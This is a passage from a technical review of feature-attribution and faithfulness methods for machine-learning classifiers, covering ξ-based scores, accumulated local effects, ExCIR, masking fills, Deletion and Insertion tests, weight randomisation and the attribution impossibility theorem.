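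Azadkia and Chatterjee's selection procedure, FOCI (feature ordering by conditional independence), adds features one at a time. It starts with the feature that has the highest Tₙ on its own, then repeatedly adds the one with the highest Tₙ given those already chosen. It stops when no remaining feature has a positive value, so the analyst doesn't have to decide in advance how many features to keep.

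When Y = x₁, FOCI picks x₁ first. The true value of T(Y, x₂ | x₁) is undefined, but the sample formula still gives a number. A point's nearest neighbour in both features is farther away in x₁ than its nearest neighbour in x₁ alone, so its output is a worse match and Tₙ is well below zero. FOCI therefore correctly stops with only x₁ selected.

FOCI is less reliable in De Carlo and colleagues' model, where ξ is 0.44 for x₁ and 0.43 for x₄, which the model ignores. Sampling error could easily lead FOCI to choose x₄ first. Once it had also chosen x₂ and x₃, x₁ would add little, and FOCI might stop without choosing it. FOCI searches for a set of features sufficient to predict the output, which may differ from the set the model uses.

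Tₙ also shares the low power of ξₙ. Chatterjee's survey mentions a later coefficient, kernel partial correlation, that can use several neighbours and has better power. P-values are harder to obtain because the known normal limit for Tₙ assumes that Y is independent of X and Z together, not just of Z given X. Without a smoothness assumption, no test of conditional independence can both control false positives and have useful power.

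### Scoring correlated features as a group

Scoring correlated features as a group avoids having to divide the credit among them. In the example, the pair (x₁, x₂) has a joint T of 1, which is correct but doesn't show that only x₁ matters. An analyst who can rerun the model can shuffle the two columns together, which preserves the relation between them. The new rows are realistic as long as the group is roughly independent of the other features.

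Someone also has to choose which features to group, and large groups need a lot of data. In an example from Borgonovo and colleagues with 10,000 rows, dividing one feature into 25 bins leaves 400 rows per bin, but dividing two features this way creates 625 cells with only 16 rows each.

### Accumulated local effects

Zhu and Apley's own remedy is to move each feature only a short distance at a time, so that the altered rows stay close to real ones. Their method divides the range of a feature into intervals with equal numbers of rows. For each row, it sets the feature to the lower and then the upper end of its interval, keeps the other features fixed, and records the change in the prediction. It then averages the changes within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right to get a curve called the accumulated local effect. The variance of this curve is the feature's main-effect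 score.

When Y = x₁, changing x₂ never changes the prediction, so x₂ scores 0, while x₁ scores 1, the variance of the output. When Y = x₁ − x₂, both features score 1 rather than close to 0. In general, if a feature contributes a separate additive term to the model, its score is the variance of that term, however strongly the features are correlated.

Averaging can cancel effects that depend on other features, so Zhu and Apley compute a total score by joining the changes from individual rows into many separate curves and taking the variance over all of them. One version joins changes of similar size, but random forests and other jagged models can inflate its scores. Another joins changes from rows with similar values of the other features, which smooths out some of the noise.

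The method takes two model runs per row for each feature. For 1,000 rows and 100 features, that is 200,000 runs, compared with 1,000 for ξₙ. In Zhu and Apley's tests on simulated and real data, the rankings resembled those of permutation and Shapley methods when correlations were mild and were more reliable when correlations were strong. They also found the method much faster than both. Zhu and Apley were testing their own method, but the zero score for ignored features follows from its definition.

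### ExCIR

Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, proposed a faster score, ExCIR, that needs only the existing predictions. It subtracts from each feature, and from the output, the midpoint between its lower and upper quartiles. If x̃ and ỹ are the results, the score is

½ (1 + Σ x̃ỹ / Σ |x̃ỹ|).

The score is 1 if the feature and the output are always on the same side of their midpoints, 0 if they are always on opposite sides, and 0.5 if the products of their deviations from those midpoints sum to zero. A symmetric parabola therefore scores 0.5, the same as no relation.

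Despite the paper's title, the score separates correlated features even less well than ξ. When Y = x₁ and the correlation is 0.9, the formula gives 1 for x₁ and 0.99 for x₂. Sengupta and colleagues tested two collinear inputs, and both scored 0.8010. For such cases they recommend a grouped version, BlockCIR, which, like other grouped scores, doesn't identify which input in the group is responsible.

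The ExCIR paper tests the method on a broad range of 29 datasets, but the results were weak. When a model used only the eight features that each method ranked highest, ExCIR's features gave an average accuracy of 0.62, the lowest of seven methods, compared with 0.73 to 0.77 for the others. The paper also reports a score of 0.0046 on a sine-shaped relation and counts this as a failure. Its formula should give about 0.5 for a relation without a trend, so the reported score appears to be on a different scale.

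They also claim that 20% to 40% of the rows are enough to reproduce the full ranking. Yet one of the five datasets they list as having the best agreement has a value of only 0.263.

A second paper, Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio*, gives a different formula under the same name. If x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the feature and the output, and m is the midpoint between them, the score is

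n[(x̄ − m)² + (ȳ − m)²] / [Σ(xᵢ − m)² + Σ(yᵢ − m)²].

This formula doesn't pair each feature value with the output in the same row, so shuffling the feature column would leave the score unchanged. As printed, it therefore can't measure dependence. The score is 0 whenever the feature and the output have the same average, even if the two columns are identical. Sengupta and colleagues report favourable results on brain recordings, simulated vehicle data and images, but those results can't show which features are related to the output unless their software uses a different formula.

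The table compares the methods on the example Y = x₁, where x₁ and x₂ have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of the ignored x₂ | New model runs for n rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ on existing data | 1 | 0.58 | None |
| ξ after shuffling every column | 1 | 0 | n in total |
| Conditional shuffling | 0.19 | 0 | n per feature |
| Conditional Shapley values, squared and averaged | 0.39 | 0.20 | Many per feature |
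| T given the other feature | 1 | Undefined | None |
| Accumulated local effects | 1 | 0 | 2n per feature |
| ExCIR, 2025 formula | 1 | 0.99 | None |
| ExCIR, 2026 formula | 0 | 0 | None |

Only accumulated local effects gives x₂ a score of 0 and x₁ its full score without running the model on unrealistic rows.

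## Whether the scores explain the model's behaviour

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "husky", and a map built from random masks gives the snowy background a ξ of 0.6. A reader of the map could draw three conclusions from that number:

- The output varied with the background when the masks darkened it.
- The classifier relies on snow when it labels ordinary photographs.
- The classifier works by detecting snow and inferring the breed from it.

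The masked runs show that the output varied with the background. The masks are independent of each other, so a region that the classifier ignored would have a ξ of 0. A significance test limits how often chance produces a high score.

Concluding that the classifier relies on snow in ordinary photographs requires further assumptions, including that it treats a darkened background much as it treats a real photograph without snow. The masked runs don't test this. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) limits its conclusions in the same way. It measures how much several kinds of map change under an adversarial perturbation, a small alteration designed to mislead the classifier. It interprets a large change as sensitivity to that perturbation, not as evidence of causal faithfulness on its own.

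ξ uses only inputs and outputs, so it cannot show how the classifier arrives at "husky". Suppose one network detects snow directly, while another rules out grass, carpet and pavement. If both return the same output for every image, they have the same ξ map. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, note that this holds for every method that removes features and records the outputs.

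### What ranking discards

Because ξₙ uses only the ranks of the outputs, it shows neither the direction of an effect nor its size in output units. Ignoring size can even reverse the order of the regions within a map. Suppose region A acts as a switch, so that the output is 0.9 if A's mask value is above 0.05 and 0 otherwise. Region B adds 0.001 times its own mask value. With independent mask values uniform between 0 and 1, the scores are:

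| Region | Largest change it can cause in the output | First-order Sobol' index | ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Above 0.999 | 0.095 |
| B | 0.001 | Below 0.001 | 0.86 |

In 95% of the runs, A is above its threshold, and B alone determines how those runs rank against each other. B therefore gets the high ξ, although its effect on the output is negligible. Plotting the average output from the same runs against each region's mask value would show the direction and size of these effects.

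### Images unlike the training data

A masked image may differ so much from the training data that the mask itself affects the output. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) altered randomly chosen pixels and found that the predicted class sometimes changed although most of the picture was still visible. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran networks on images containing only the fill used for masking. For most of the fills they tested, the networks still predicted a class with confidence. A patch that looks empty to a person can therefore push the network's prediction towards some class.

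A patch of sky might have a high ξ because blackening it makes the picture look like a night scene. The score would be correct for the masked images but misleading about the original photograph.

Lin and colleagues calculate how large the problem can be for two models whose outputs lie between −1 and 1 and which agree on every realistic input. If 90% of the altered inputs are realistic, the models' average outputs after the same features are removed can differ by at most 0.2. If none are realistic, they can differ by 2, the largest difference possible in that range. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that modified models to hide their use of sensitive features from LIME and SHAP. A developer could hide it from ξ in the same way, by making the model switch to a harmless rule whenever an input looked artificial.

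Scoring real rows instead of altered ones closes that loophole, but then correlated features share credit. Another option is to train the model on masked inputs, so that they fall within its training distribution. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this in its definition of faithfulness, which always refers to a stated family of interventions and a stated tolerance. The attribution has to predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance, and the model has to have been trained on the altered inputs, or at least with a penalty that covers them. A ξ map of an ordinary classifier would fail the training condition. It would also need a way to convert scores into predicted effects before anyone could check them, because a ξ of 0.6 doesn't predict a change of any particular size.

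### More natural replacements

Cohen and colleagues used an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to grade existing attribution methods while trying to keep the altered images natural. For each photograph, they take the 10% of patches that a method's map ranks highest and prompt the generator to fill them with the classifier's second-ranked class. If the classifier predicts "husky" and ranks "wolf" second, the prompt is "wolf", and they count the map as successful only if the prediction changes to "wolf". They repeat this with larger shares of the picture, up to 50%, and compare the results with three older ways of altering pixels, which count a change to any class as a success.

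On three convolutional networks, the older tests all ranked SmoothGrad first, while the new test ranked either GradCAM or FullGrad first. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image, GradCAM works from the network's internal feature maps, and FullGrad is another gradient-based method. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad did well on the older tests because its high scores are scattered over the whole picture, so altering those pixels disrupts the image everywhere.

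They also included a map of random scores and measured how far, on average, the real methods scored from it. A larger distance is better:

| Replacement | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blurring | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Image generator | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

On a vision transformer, blurring and using the average colour worked about as well as the generator, which suggests that transformers are more robust to crude alterations.

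In a survey, 22 people gave 656 judgements on pairs of maps, choosing the one that better matched the picture and its label. They overwhelmingly preferred the map that the new test had ranked first. This measures whether a map looks plausible to people, which doesn't establish that it is faithful to the model. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them, a faithful map highlights the snow, and most people would think it looks wrong.

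The test is also partly circular, because when the prediction changes as intended, the credit depends on a second map, which the attribution method under test produces for the altered picture. The test covers only classes that the generator can draw recognisably, which were 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 for two of the networks.

Picard and colleagues object to generated fills in general, using the example of a husky in snow. If a classifier relies on the snow, a correct map marks the background, but the generator will replace that background with more snow. The evidence is still in the picture, so the correct map scores badly. Prompting the generator for a different class reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a generated wolf may well have snow around it too.

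An analyst could compute ξ with generated fills, but 500 masks would require generating 500 images for a single photograph. Cohen and colleagues need only about ten generation steps per image for grading, and they cite at least 300 for an earlier attribution method that used generated fills.

### Deletion and insertion

The Deletion and Insertion scores, which are computed by removing or adding pixels in order of importance, also need a fill for the missing pixels. Picard and colleagues computed both scores with 11 fills for more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50. The Deletion ranking of the methods changed substantially with the fill, so a researcher could make a favoured method look better by choosing the right one.

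The Insertion ranking was much more stable, but for a bad reason, since on average 80% of the score came from images unlike the training data. Picard and colleagues identified these images by comparing each one's internal features in the network with those of the nearest training image. Insertion starts from a blank picture, so the highest score goes to whichever map makes the image resemble the training data in the fewest steps. Most of the Deletion score came from images closer to the training data.

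The dependence on the fill isn't a quirk of deep networks, because it appears even in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Blacking out a pixel changes the output by the pixel's weight times its value. Adding random noise changes it by the weight times the noise, whatever the pixel's value. Consider two pixels, with noise that averages 0.5:

| | Change when blacked out | Average change with added noise |
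|---|---|---|
| Weight 2, value 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Weight 1, value 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Picard and colleagues proved that, for a linear model, occlusion, RISE and two gradient methods that take pixel values into account get the best Deletion score when the test replaces pixels with black. When the test adds uniform noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad get the best score. The two versions of the test therefore favour different rankings of the pixels, even though everything about the model is known.

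An analyst can easily end up testing a perturbation map with the same perturbation used to build it. In the linear model, a ξ map built with black masks ranks pixels by the size of weight times value. If all these products are positive, this order gets the best possible Deletion score when Deletion also uses black. A good score then shows only that the map describes how the model responds to blackened pixels, which is the response the analyst used to build it. The HSIC maps in *Making Sense of Dependence* also used a black fill, so a test with black pixels would favour them too. A fairer test would use a different fill from the one used to build the map.

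Deletion can also underestimate the quality of a ξ map. A region that lowers the class score may correctly have a high ξ, but removing it early raises the class score, which worsens the map's deletion result.

Picard and colleagues propose a fill image optimised so that the network's last hidden layer outputs zeros. It removed more information than the standard fills and stayed closer to the training data. However, a separate image must be made for each network. Making one requires access to the network's internals, which an analyst of a black box doesn't have.

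*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) still reports both scores, using noise computed separately for each image to keep the altered images close to the training data. Its masks did better than occlusion only after about 20% of the pixels had changed. Picard and colleagues would object to this noise, since they argue that a fill derived from the image still carries information about it.

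### Retraining after removal

In *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, Tan summarises a different way to deal with unfamiliar images, proposed by Hooker and colleagues. The tester removes the pixels that a map ranks highest, fills the gaps, and retrains the network on the altered images. Because the new network has been trained on images with filled-in pixels, any loss of accuracy should come from the missing information. Tan cautions that the result may no longer apply to the original model.

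Retraining can understate how much the original model relied on a feature. Suppose a model uses only x₁ to predict a target that equals x₁, and a second feature, x₂, has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. If the tester replaces x₁ with its average, the original model explains none of the variation in the target. A linear model retrained on the altered data uses x₂ instead and explains 81% of the variation. The retraining test therefore shows a loss of only 19%, even though the original model relied entirely on x₁.

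Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so a retrained image classifier can often use the remaining pixels in place of the removed ones. The test measures how much information the removed pixels held that the remaining ones lack, which depends more on the data than on the model. It also takes a lot of computation, because the classifier must be retrained for each combination of method and share of pixels removed. Comparing five methods at five levels of removal takes 25 training runs.

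### Randomising the weights

An attribution map that explains a trained network should change if the network's learned weights are randomised. Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into a test in 2018, which Sriram and Conati (2023) describe in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*. The tester replaces the weights of one layer with random numbers, produces a new map for the same image and compares it with the original. Adebayo and colleagues tested six gradient-based methods and found that the maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, while those from Guided Backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM hardly changed when the random weights were in the lower layers.

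*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applies a variant to neural networks that plan delivery routes. It alters the stop with the highest attribution and records how often the network's next decision changes:

| Network | Trained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| ATT | 47% | 27% |
| UNIMP | 49% | 12% |
| UNIMPMOE | 47% | 14% |

The large gaps are hard to interpret. A network with random weights still computes a function of its inputs, and a faithful method should find the inputs that affect its output. A small gap could mean that the attribution is poor, or that the random network's output changes easily.

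Sriram and Conati treat it as necessary for faithfulness that an explanation changes when the model's weights are randomised. This can't be sufficient, because pure noise also passes the test. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues found in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision* that a map of random numbers ranked well on this test, since it was different every time. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) explains why mathematically. If two maps can't be negatively related on average, their expected Spearman coefficient is lowest when they are unrelated, as they are when one is random noise.

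With 500 runs, the ξ coefficient of a region with no effect has a standard deviation of about 0.028, so a new set of masks changes the map even if the network stays the same. Sriram and Conati count a map as sensitive if its structural similarity to the original falls below 0.99 (1 means identical). Sampling error alone could lower a ξ map's similarity below 0.99. A better test would use the same masks for both networks and compare the change in the map with the difference between two maps of the trained network made from separate sets of masks.

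An unchanged saliency map doesn't prove that the model is stable. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, made subtle changes to chest X-rays and brain scans. For one commercial prototype, a standard measure of accuracy (the area under the ROC curve) fell by 8.6% while the map did not change. Two radiologists shown pairs of X-rays identified the altered ones less than 45% of the time. A ξ map could fail in the same way, because an alteration that halves every output doesn't change their ranks.

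### Planting a known feature

The most direct test is to build a model or a dataset in which the right answer is known. A developer might add a watermark to every X-ray of a diseased patient and remove all other clues, so that an accurate classifier must use the watermark. Aggarwal and colleagues ran a synthetic test of this kind on SensX.

What the developer plants matters a great deal for ξ. Suppose that the output is yes or no, and that on/off masks show each region half the time:

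| What produces a "yes" | ξ of each planted mark |
|---|---|
| A single mark is visible | 1 |
| Two marks are both visible | 0.33 |
| Exactly one of two marks is visible | 0 |

A fair test of ξ has to include features that act together. ξ would look perfect in a test where the output depends on a single mark, and useless in one where the output depends on whether exactly one of two marks is present.

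Researchers can also use planted features to check the other tests. *AttributionLab* (2023) compared Insertion and Deletion with a known ground truth and found only limited agreement when the network had not seen masked images in training.

Success with a planted feature may not carry over to real models, which are more complicated. A method that finds a watermark when the network has nothing else to use may still miss a faint texture when the network combines hundreds of clues. The developer also has to check that the network learned to use the planted feature. If it relied on a leftover clue elsewhere in the picture instead, a correct map would look wrong.

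### When the metrics disagree

Careful researchers often report several faithfulness metrics, but these frequently contradict each other. Stassin and colleagues applied 14 metrics, six of them for faithfulness, to nine attribution methods, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 2,000 smaller images from CIFAR10. They added three dummy maps that don't depend on the network: random numbers, the output of an edge detector, and a smooth blob in the centre of the picture.

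No pair of faithfulness metrics agreed significantly on every network and dataset. With a white fill, Kendall's τ between two of the metrics was −0.67, so they put about five out of six pairs of methods in opposite orders. With a uniform noise fill, τ between the same two metrics was close to zero. Only one metric, which removes patches instead of single pixels, ranked the methods in much the same order whatever the fill.

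No faithfulness metric consistently ranked all three dummy maps near the bottom, although they should have come last. On ResNet-50, the metric equivalent to Deletion gave the random map a good rank.

Part of the disagreement arises because the metrics are based on different assumptions about what a score means. Sensitivity-N, which *AttributionLab* also examined, blacks out N random pixels, adds up their scores and correlates the total with the predicted probability. Adding up scores makes sense for Shapley values, which are meant to be summed, but makes little sense for ξ, whose values don't add up. An analyst should check that a metric suits the type of score before choosing it.

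Attribution methods with similar scores can also give different explanations of the same network. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, three methods differed by no more than 0.02 in how often altering the top-ranked stop changed the decision, but they highlighted different families of features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several dissimilar metrics and reporting where they disagree. This is sensible, but it leaves open which metric to believe. The disagreement would matter less if each result were reported with the perturbation used, because two maps can both be right about different alterations.

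### The impossibility theorem

Experiments can only show how a method did on particular models. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general limit for methods with two properties:

- Completeness means that the scores of all features add up to the output for this input minus the average output over a baseline, such as the training data or a black image.
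- Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties.

The theorem concerns how a model's output changes when one feature changes by a limited amount around a given input. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise or lower the chance of approval. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, in the worst case over the possible models, any rule for answering this from the income score is no better than a coin toss, because it detects the behaviour in question no more often than it raises a false alarm.

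The simplest illustration has one feature, with input x = 0 and a baseline uniform between −1 and 1. The models f(x) = x, f(x) = −x and f(x) = 0 all have an output of 0 at this point and an average output of 0, so completeness forces each score to be 0, even though the output rises with x in the first model, falls in the second and is constant in the third. The general proof changes a model only outside the neighbourhood of the input. This changes the average output and can produce any desired score without affecting the model's behaviour near the input, which is the behaviour in question.

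This assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood and that the class of models is flexible enough to contain the bent versions, as ordinary neural networks are.

Bilodeau and colleagues offer two answers to the objection that such models are artificial and that real training would rarely produce them. First, they show that for the simple family f(x) = axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the score at x = 1 contradicts the slope more than a quarter of the time for suitable baselines. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked the scores against the true effect of moving one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

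The theorem does not cover ξ, which satisfies neither completeness nor linearity. Completeness fails because doubling every output doubles the total that the scores must add up to but leaves ξ unchanged. Linearity fails because the ξ of X₁ is 1 when the output is X₁ and 0.3 when the output is X₁ + X₂, although X₁ enters both models in the same way.

The theorem doesn't cover ξ, but ξ may still fail, because the problem behind the theorem affects it too. An unaltered region has a mask value of 1. If one model's output always equals the mask value, and another's equals it up to 0.9 and then stays constant, ξ is 1 for both. Slightly dimming the unaltered region changes the first model's output but not the second's. ξ doesn't distinguish the models because it also depends on their outputs when the region is nearly black. ξ also has no sign, so it doesn't show an applicant whether to raise or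 lower an input.

The analyst can fix the slight-dimming problem by drawing masks only between 0.9 and 1. The model that stays flat then has a constant output, for which ξ is undefined, while the other model still scores 1. Restricting the range amounts to dropping the theorem's assumption that the baseline reaches outside the neighbourhood.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proved that attributions that add up to the output can fail for much simpler functions when a single group of features is correlated. It also proved a positive result for methods that score groups of features instead of single ones.

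### A question with a testable answer

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then running the model enough times to complete it. Suppose the task is to determine whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%, for a model whose output never changes faster than its input. According to their formula, five runs at random values detect a sensitive feature at least 92% of the time and never flag an insensitive one. For ten features that may act jointly, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the number of runs rises to about 20,000, because each extra feature multiplies it by 2.5.

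Screening is a task of this kind, and one where ξ can save runs. Suppose a map based on 500 runs picks out 8 of 64 regions, and the analyst wants to ignore the other 56. The low scores alone don't justify that, since regions that act only in combination also score zero. But the analyst can check all 56 together:

1. Draw 300 new masks and record the predicted class for each.
2. Keep the mask values of the 8 chosen regions, redraw the other 56, and run the model again.
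3. Count how often the predicted class changes.

If the class never changes, the analyst can be 95% confident that redrawing the 56 regions changes it in less than 1% of cases. If the class changes in 20 of the 300 pairs, the selection has left out something that affects it, however low the individual scores were. The check takes 600 runs, and it doesn't depend on whether ξ is a good measure of importance, because ξ was used only to choose which regions to keep.

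The result still applies only to masked images. To find out whether the husky classifier relies on snow in ordinary photographs, the analyst needs to test it on ordinary photographs of huskies on grass and other dogs in snow. If the classifier relies on snow, it should miss many of the huskies on grass and label some of the other dogs as huskies.
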